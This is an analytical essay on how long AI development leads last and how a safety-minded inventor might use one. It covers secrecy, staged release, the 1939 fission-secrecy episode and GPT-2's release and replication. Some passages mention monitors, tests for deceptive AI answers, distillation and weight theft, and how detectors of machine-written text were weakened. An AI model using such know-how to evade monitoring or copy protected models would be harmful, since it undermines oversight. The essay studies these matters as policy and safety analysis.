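# What a safety-focused inventor could do with a lead of a few months

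## What a lead is and how long AI leads last

In AI development, a lead is the time between one developer reaching an ability and the first rival reaching it. Leads matter for safety because a careful developer can decide alone whether to publish the method behind a new kind of system, who may use the system, and how much to test it first, but only until a rival catches up.

Safety researchers worry about situations in which a developer, which may be a large company or a handful of people, builds something far more capable than what came before. The developer believes it is dangerous, either because people could misuse it or because nobody knows how to control it well. The developer also expects others to build something similar within months, since they are working on the same problems with similar tools. With a lead that short, the developer has to choose which precautions to take, whereas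 ten years would leave time for almost any of them.

A follower is a developer that reaches the same ability later, whether by copying or independently. Matching a model means reaching comparable measured ability by any route. Replicating it means rebuilding that particular model from what is publicly known about it, which is much harder. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, but can't rebuild it from scratch with the weights alone. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) therefore distinguishes "open weights", which anyone can download, from "open source", where the developer also releases the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the usual open-source standard for disclosing training data. Rivals still match models,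 including those whose weights nobody has released.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or loss of ability that comes with building a safe version of a system instead of an unsafe one. If the safe version takes four months longer to build, a developer with a three-month lead cannot build it and still be first.

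### How a lead ends

A lead most commonly ends when another laboratory makes the same discovery independently. AI laboratories read the same papers and buy similar chips, and researchers tend to develop big ideas in pieces. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but machine-translation researchers had already been using attention, its central operation, for about three years. A laboratory that lacks only the last piece may be closer to the discovery than its published work suggests.

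Publication is faster. Google researchers described the transformer in a paper, and other laboratories built on it without having to discover it themselves. Ideas also spread when people change jobs. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain, helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and left at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The founders brought with them an early conviction that simple methods improve steadily with more computing power and data, so that insight reached a second company without anyone stealing a document.

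In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that people were surely trying to steal "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and might be succeeding. Someone who steals such a method still has to train a model, but can then go on to train better ones. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working system at once, though the thief may not learn much about how to build the next one.

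A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives, a technique called distillation, which requires only access to the product. There is little firm evidence on how much this shortens leads. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, that these companies were falling behind as a result, and that this strengthened the case for guarding the weights. His argument for guarding the weights is sound, because a rival that can no longer easily distill a model has more reason to steal it.

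The last way a lead can shrink is that rivals learn the thing can be done. Before anyone has succeeded, a rival risks spending a year on work that leads nowhere. Once rivals know it is possible, they move money and staff to the problem. OpenAI was first with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it did not publish the training recipe. About six months later, in March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that others, including Anthropic, had made their own. Withholding the paper and guarding the weights does nothing to prevent this unless the developer also keeps the invention's existence secret.

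### Where the lead comes from

Two developers may each be six months ahead and have quite different freedom of action, because their leads rest on different things.

If the lead rests on computing power, disclosure gives away relatively little, since a rival who learns the method still lacks the chips to use it at the same scale. The leader can show its work to outside testers, publish its safety methods, and perhaps stop for some weeks and make up part of the lost time by spending more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

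A rough calculation turns such a ratio into time. Amodei estimated in March 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. If both sides have the same methods, a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power reaches the same level about a year later, and one with half reaches it about six months later. The national ratio of roughly seven to one would then imply a lead of about 17 months, which is longer than the actual gap between American and Chinese models shown in the figures below. The calculation ignores how each country divides its chips among companies, and followers can also learn from the leader, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for forecasting.

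By contrast, a lead that rests on an idea can end in an afternoon if the idea leaks. Any outside expert who learns how the system works could pass the idea on, even one brought in to check its safety. Without a leak, the length of the lead depends on how hard the idea is for others to find, which the inventor is badly placed to judge, having already found it.

Sometimes a lead depends almost entirely on secrecy, because several rivals could follow within weeks if they knew what to try. The leader then has time to think and experiment in private but can do little in public, because a product launch or a warning to the authorities may reveal what to try. Sometimes rivals are slow because they doubt the approach or have put their money elsewhere. The leader's own success can end this kind of lead by changing their minds. Amodei (2026) concedes something similar about his own company in *We Must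 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

### How long leads last in late 2026

Leads between the top American AI companies are short. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in describing leads as short, since the same passage calls a six-week delay at Anthropic very substantial, and six weeks looks larger when leads are short. But outside measurements support his estimates.

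The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. When Epoch AI compared models with downloadable weights to models without, an average gap of 8 points corresponded to an average lag of four months. At that rate, Google's three-point gap would be about six weeks. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above October's leaders, or around ten weeks by the same crude conversion.

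Most published measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their lag behind the top models measures how long an ability takes to reach anyone with enough hardware, who can then remove the safeguards. This matters at least as much for safety as a lead in the sense used here. Such a lead usually ends sooner, because the first rival to match a top model is usually another company that keeps its weights private.

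*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Earlier releases fall in the same range, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

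The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. That placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Still, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own evaluations of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, that it lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for previous open-weight models.

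Estimates of how far open models lag differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards questions they have seen, which would make the lag look smaller on public tests. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting data from the AI evaluation group METR on the length of task a model can complete.

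All these counts measure the time between releases, but a developer has an ability before releasing it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months. A leader that holds back a finished model has a longer lead than the public record shows, unless a rival is holding one back too. Raschka raises the same caveat about private models.

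### A new idea and a larger model

Nearly all of this record comes from companies that were ahead because they had a larger or better-trained model of a kind everyone already understood. The inventor of a new architecture, or basic system design, would be in a different position.

Such inventions are rare. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. Three of those six fall within the past decade. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) summarises the most extreme picture of what might come next, drawn from older debates, in which a small team using very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman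 in days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes still takes this kind of scenario seriously, but many researchers do not. They point out that new designs have usually started as modest improvements that needed years of further work before they produced large gains.

The inventor's whole secret might fit on a page. A company that leads through scale relies on data centres, a large engineering staff and many small tricks, so a rival who photographed one page would gain very little. If the inventor's design also runs on ordinary hardware, that page would give a rival nearly everything needed to copy it. The inventor may also be poor, and once the idea is out, a follower with a thousand times the computing power could take the lead within weeks.

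On the other hand, no one may be trying to catch up with the inventor. The large companies watch one another closely, and each knows roughly what the others are attempting, but they might not look at an obscure group or might not believe what they saw. The inventor's lead could last for years or end with a single email, so the leads measured in 2026 are a weak guide to how long the inventor would have.

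### How much of a lead is usable

A developer cannot spend the whole of a lead on making the system safer. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and needs two months to test what the system can do. If nobody knows exactly how far behind the nearest rival is, a prudent developer would plan for a lead of only five months, which leaves three for making the system safer.

A month is a reasonable allowance for uncertainty. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share data on how their models are progressing in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The deduction for testing could be smaller, because some safety work can continue during the tests. But the same two deductions would use up all of a three-month lead, which is closer to the gap between the top American companies.

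People have proposed several ways for a developer to use a lead. It can withhold the invention by not publishing the method or not releasing the model. It can stage the release, putting out smaller or restricted versions first and watching for harm before releasing fuller ones; one variant gives early access to people who can fix the weaknesses the model exposes. It can build safety features into the first version, on by default, in the hope that followers copy them along with everything else. Or it can slow its own work on capability and let rivals catch up while it works on alignment. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sketches a plan of this last kind for a company two to nine months ahead.

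In contrast to all of these, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that months would not be enough. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

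## The case for keeping the invention secret

An inventor who is unsure how to use a lead has a reason to keep the invention secret while deciding. The inventor can still publish later but cannot undo publication, and every other use of the lead requires having some of it left.

Publishing also shortens the lead directly. Suppose the nearest rival would need six months to find the idea alone, but only two months to build a system from a published description. By publishing on the first day, the inventor gives up four of the six months. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) explains why those months could matter, using the example of a safety mechanism that would take six months to design, build and test, and that nobody could start on until the rest of the system worked. A leader with close rivals could not spend six months on it and stay ahead. And if many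 developers are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom thinks openness does less harm in the early years of a technology, because whatever a laboratory publishes then would probably have spread anyway by the time dangerous systems arrive, so he does not oppose it in general. But an inventor with a working system and a few months' lead is past those early years.

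Secrecy does the least harm when few others are close to the idea, because few laboratories are then wasting effort on the same problem and few outsiders could do much with an explanation. The secret is also likely to last longer then, whereas it lasts only weeks if a dozen laboratories are weeks away.

### Two organisations that chose secrecy

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update* calls the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than current methods, so it was closer to the lone inventor's position than most laboratories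 are.

MIRI's main worry was that nobody can tell in advance whether an insight about alignment will also make AI more powerful. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result but doesn't make computers any faster. Those would be safe to publish as widely as possible. Others might be like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Publishing one of those might speed up everyone's work on capability. MIRI thought it could take years to learn which kind it had found, and concluded that it should delay publishing.

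The policy also affected how people thought. MIRI's researchers reported that they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked through, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers before making it public. The evidence is only the researchers' own impressions, but secrecy seems likely to help anyone who has to explore a dangerous idea to find out whether it works.

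MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and to reduce the feedback it got from scientists elsewhere. It also admitted that the option to publish loses value over time, because the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely it is that someone has found it independently. For an inventor with a lead of a few months, recruitment hardly matters, but the loss of feedback could be serious.

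In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it was turning towards policy and public outreach. Its experience suggests that a small group can keep ideas private for years. But MIRI never faced the hardest decision, which is whether to keep a working invention secret when rivals are about to match it.

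Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a business that keeps its work secret. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its website describes it as a "straight-shot" laboratory with a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. SSI planned to release nothing before then, so that commercial pressure would not distort the work. But it also intends to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

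SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. So secrecy need not prevent fundraising, at least for a founder as famous as Sutskever. Still, SSI had to show its work to somebody. Nvidia, which also supplies SSI's competitors, invested after getting rare access to the research. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. There is no public evidence that SSI's ideas leaked through Nvidia or Gross, but an inventor who needs investors and staff will have to trust people in similar positions. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to show its first product.

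Sutskever had begun to reconsider the plan by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he answered. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people can see what it does. He argued that an essay about a future AI cannot prepare people the way watching one can. Over the previous year he had put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", which he said might affect SSI's plans. He also expected even a straight shot to end in a gradual release.

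His reasons concern the public's need to see powerful AI. Patel separately objected that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer largely by putting them into use, noticing failures and correcting them. He could not think of a technology that had become safe mostly because its makers thought hard about safety. Bostrom offers a reason why outside scrutiny may help with safety in particular. Developers find out quickly whether a system is capable, because it either does the task or doesn't, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so it is easier for them to fool themselves about safety.

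An inventor can reduce this problem without publishing by letting trusted testers use the system and look for dangerous behaviour, while keeping how it works secret from them. The testers couldn't examine what was causing the behaviour they found, and they would learn that the invention exists, which is a risk. But a handful of testers under a confidentiality agreement would reveal far less than a paper.

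### The physicists' attempts at secrecy

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Physicists soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting, which they named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each splitting nucleus also released two or more neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and that someone might use this to make a bomb.

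Szilard tried to keep research on a nuclear chain reaction secret. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for neutrons released by fission, and raised the possibility of withholding the results. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did a group there under Enrico Fermi. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to it, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. Joliot-Curie's group published its own detection in *Nature* on March 18. Szilard and his colleagues then asked the French to withhold further results, but Joliot-Curie refused, so the Columbia physicists published too. On April 22, the French group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth,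 in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of nuclear explosives.

One group's refusal was enough to end the secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, and each may misjudge its value, the action happens if just one of them overestimates that value enough. Suppose five groups hold the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With ten groups, it is about 65%.

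Because of the unilateralist's curse, an inventor who wants to publish, but learns that others with the same idea have chosen not to, should take their judgement seriously and suspect an error of their own. The inventor should also expect somebody else to publish eventually, and so should not rely on the secret holding. While only one group has the idea, only its staff and anyone they have told could reveal it.

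Szilard's second attempt went better and involved far fewer people. The kind of nuclear reactor he had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In early 1940 at Columbia, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found the figure low enough to make a graphite reactor promising. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish it. Fermi objected angrily, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist at the university, also asked him to hold it back.

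German physicists had to measure graphite's neutron absorption themselves. In Heidelberg in early 1941, Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water, nearly all of it from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed in 1943. By the end of the war the Germans had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

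Historians disagree about how much of this was due to secrecy. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Bothe's mistake was decisive. If so, publishing Fermi's figure might have mattered, because it could have exposed the mistake. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, puts much more weight on cost. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had shown that impurities could explain the bad result, and German army officials knew that purer graphite might work. They judged it too expensive to produce when they could get heavy water from Norway. Werner Heisenberg's early theoretical reports had also favoured heavy water before Bothe's 1941 result. On this account, publication might have changed little. Secrecy kept a useful correction from the Germans, but it is unclear whether this changed their choice.

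If Bethe is right, secrecy worked because a rival had tried the approach, got a bad result and moved on. Similarly, an AI laboratory may have tested a flawed version of the inventor's architecture and abandoned it, and even a short announcement of success could prompt it to try again. Secrecy would not have this benefit if several laboratories were already getting good results.

Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret weapons project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, but Flerov reached the right conclusion from the missing papers alone. An obscure inventor is less likely to be noticed this way than a large laboratory whose researchers suddenly stop publishing.

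Rivals who suspect a secret project may also race harder. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considers it justified to fear that a few people will hold the power to create advanced AI and decide its values. People with that fear have no reason to trust a developer who hides everything. Bostrom's answer is to be open about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to put speed before safety. SSI can do this because its existence is public, but an inventor whose safety depends on nobody knowing about the invention cannot reassure anyone.

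### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The physicists had an obvious adversary, but for AI research in general it is less clear whether publication does more to help people cause harm or prevent it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to think this through in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after OpenAI decided to hold back the full GPT-2. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. For defenders, they ask whether publication would prompt more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

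In computer security, it is often better to disclose a bug, because attackers may already have found it and publishing it puts pressure on the company responsible to fix it. The company can usually write a patch, and users can install it within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against carrying this habit over to AI. Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people or institutions that can't be fixed with a patch, such as a reader's inability to tell whether a person wrote a message. Adapting may mean changing how millions of people behave, and some problems may have no good solution. AI that finds bugs in software is an exception, because programmers can patch what it finds.

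Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with misuse. The inventor also has to worry about a developer who means no harm but builds the system carelessly, and should change the test to count such a developer among the attackers.

Some of these developers would find the architecture anyway within months, so publication would only bring the date forward for them, but those months are the inventor's entire lead. Others, such as criminal groups and small companies, might not find it for years. How many of them could use it depends on how much computing power it needs. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the graphics chips of 2017, which he said were equivalent to roughly two of today's. If an architecture's advantages show up on so little hardware, almost anyone who reads about it could use it. Publication would be very hard to defend if the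 architecture could also reach dangerous ability on little hardware, a scenario that Byrnes takes seriously. If dangerous ability still requires a large data centre, publication mainly helps a few big companies.

Publication would also let alignment researchers start looking for ways to control systems of the new kind, and they might see problems that the inventor had missed. But they can't produce the equivalent of a software patch, because a safety method protects people only if every developer of such a system uses it, and some won't. Researchers can also do part of this work with supervised access to the system, without a paper that explains how to build one.

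By this test, withholding the architecture is the better choice, at least while the inventor has a real lead. The case weakens as rivals catch up. If three laboratories are two weeks from building the same system, secrecy protects little, and the inventor may do more good by warning people. The case for secrecy also varies between parts of the invention. A description of how the system fails could help defenders a great deal while being of little use to a rival trying to build one.

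### Publishing the safety work alone

This suggests a middle course, in which the developer keeps its capability methods private and publishes its safety methods. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't lead to other kinds of openness. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to governments. If one country finds a better way to detect deceptive answers and keeps it secret, other countries will keep building less safe systems, and the risk of someone losing control stays the same. If it publishes the method, every country becomes safer and, the post argues, it gives up almost no lead. Publication lowers the alignment tax for followers because they no longer have to do the research themselves.

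The argument works only if safety methods can be separated from capability methods. The post first says that alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models, but then acknowledges that some methods serve both purposes. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Developers valued this as a way to make models follow instructions, but it also made the models much more useful. For methods that serve both purposes, the post suggests removing the details that bear on capability. Where that is impossible, it says that losing a little of the lead is acceptable.

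A safety method is easiest to separate from the invention when it does not depend on how the system works inside. A developer can publish a set of tests for deception, or a design for a monitor that checks what a system does, without describing the system. Reports of failures that testers provoked are often safe to publish too, though they may reveal what the system can do. These are close to MIRI's interval arithmetic because they help the user understand the risks without making the system stronger.

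With a new architecture, the inventor's most valuable safety knowledge is also harder to share without revealing the design. Followers can already borrow general tests from the published literature, but they do not know how this particular kind of system goes wrong or how to prevent it. A tool that reads the system's internal states for signs of deception has to specify what those states are, and a competent rival could work out much of the design from that. A training method that keeps the system under control may also be what makes it work well enough to use. If the inventor removed the revealing details, followers would have a method they could not apply.

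The inventor can write up the safety methods during the lead, in enough detail for others to use, and release them once a rival has announced or published a similar system. By then the details would reveal little. This is only a partial solution, because followers would design their first systems without help, though they would have it before most of them had built anything large. The inventor would also have to notice quickly that a rival had gone public and have the documents ready that day. The plan fails if the first rival to catch up stays silent too, since neither would know that the other needed the safety work.

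## The case for staged release, and how GPT-2 went

An inventor who keeps a system secret has to guess what other people would do with it. Staged release reduces the guesswork, because the inventor can see how people use a weak version before releasing a stronger one.

The argument for staged release starts from a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody can tell what a technology will do to society until many people use it, and by then it is very hard to withdraw. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based partly on interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane interprets staged release as an attempt to learn about a technology's effects faster while slowing its spread. The developer releases a weak version first. If it does little harm, the developer has some reason to expect the same of a slightly stronger one, and if it does a lot, the developer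 can withhold the stronger versions.

The wait also gives researchers outside the company time to build tools that detect the system's output, and gives the public time to get used to the idea that such a system exists. The wait has no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Staged release works only if the weak version is similar enough to the strong one for its effects to be informative, and the strong one stays out of reach in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later. A rival can also cut a staged release short by publishing an equivalent model, as happened to OpenAI in 2019.

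### What OpenAI built and what it feared

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It was a transformer like its predecessor, GPT, but with more than ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI's lead therefore came from scale, and it had no new architecture to protect.

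GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text coherently for a page or more. In OpenAI's best-known example, it turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did much worse on technical subjects and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

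OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version, and withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected its strategy to limit how many would do so at first.

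OpenAI had more than one motive for the way it released GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that colleagues who tried the model in 2018 had urged the company not to release it before the American midterm elections. He also said that the company wanted to withhold it partly as "a symbolic thing", to show that a laboratory could break the habit of publishing everything. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote in a blog post that a related design might generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon discuss the same ability, and wanted to frame the discussion first.

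OpenAI first called its plan a staged release in May, when it released the second of four model sizes. The four were 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on November 5. (OpenAI first reported the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million because of a counting error.) It released the May model partly because many others could already train one of that size. So the schedule depended on what rivals could do as well as on what OpenAI had learned about harm.

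### What the nine months produced

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting GPT-2's writing.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, summarises the strict terms of the partnership agreement. Partners could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and every additional partner raised the risk of a leak.

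An arrangement like this lets the developer control its critics' access to the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers can report unflattering results without fear of losing theirs. An inventor with a lead of a few months could hardly set up such a board alone, but could ask one trusted outsider to choose the testers.

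**Credibility.** Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the most informative experiment. They gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and had it write 300 stories. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72, and the full model 6.91.

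The difference in credibility between stories from the two largest models was small and not statistically significant. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. The full model did have a small advantage that the averages don't show. Of the 200 readers, 19 gave it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next size down. That would help someone who generated many stories and kept only the best. Many readers noticed factual mistakes and explained them away, and none said they thought a machine had written the story.

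**Detection.** OpenAI first built a simple detector that looked at the words and word pairs in a text. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it identified the smallest model's writing with 88% accuracy and the full model's with 74%. OpenAI then trained another language model for the task, which reached about 95% on the full model.

OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 95%, most of its accusations could be false. Suppose machines write 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five of every six accusations will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten human posts. Detectors were also easy to weaken. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews,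 detection accuracy fell to 76%.

One of these results casts doubt on the reasoning behind staged release. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on the writing of large models worked well on the writing of small ones, but detectors trained on small models did worse on large ones. Anyone who had only the early releases would therefore have been poorly prepared for the last. OpenAI worked around this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of writing from each of the four models, including those it was still withholding. A developer can help others prepare for a model this way without releasing any version of it, although rivals can also train on the samples.

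**Misuse.** OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the software to carry them out. OpenAI attributed this talk, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. This suggests that the warning had attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

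The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible. They trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with its ideology. But in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It could not rule out misuse by skilled criminals or states, because they do not plan in public forums, and it knew several governments had experimented with the model.

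### How others replicated GPT-2

Other groups replicated GPT-2 while this research was going on, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. It had trouble finding out more, because laboratories rarely discuss unreleased work and OpenAI often didn't know whom to ask.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news. They had started work only in April. Members of the team had applied for access to GPT-2, found the terms too restrictive for their research, and built their own model. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers needed them to develop defences. His team had found, for example, that Grover was good at recognising its own writing. The team held back its largest model at first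 but emailed it to researchers who asked. It also published the training code, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2. He had never worked with a transformer before, and he estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours on the project. Google gave him free computing power that he later valued at about $43,000. He planned to release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

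OpenAI staff spoke with Leahy for about an hour and explained how governments might use such a model for disinformation. He found them open and respectful, but still leaned towards releasing his model. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that one day somebody would build something truly dangerous and would need other researchers to respect a decision to wait. Leahy did not want to become the famous example of someone who refused to respect such a decision, and he kept the model private. In a post quoted at length in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that researchers should not have to fear "ridicule for delaying release".

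Leahy's model was far weaker than GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, he reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 18.67 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released, and some commenters therefore called his decision symbolic. He still thought the model might give someone a shortcut to a better one, but he gave up much less than he had first believed. His case shows that an argument about norms can persuade a person who disagrees about the immediate danger, but not that it would persuade a company with a valuable product.

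The first successful public replication came on August 22, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a model as large as the full GPT-2 that anyone could download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they took Grover's published code and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, so they collected similar pages, then removed duplicates and very short texts. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane, comparing the figures, puts it slightly behind the full GPT-2 but ahead of the 774-million version.

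They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google had again provided free. The whole project used about ten times as much computing because they trained ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

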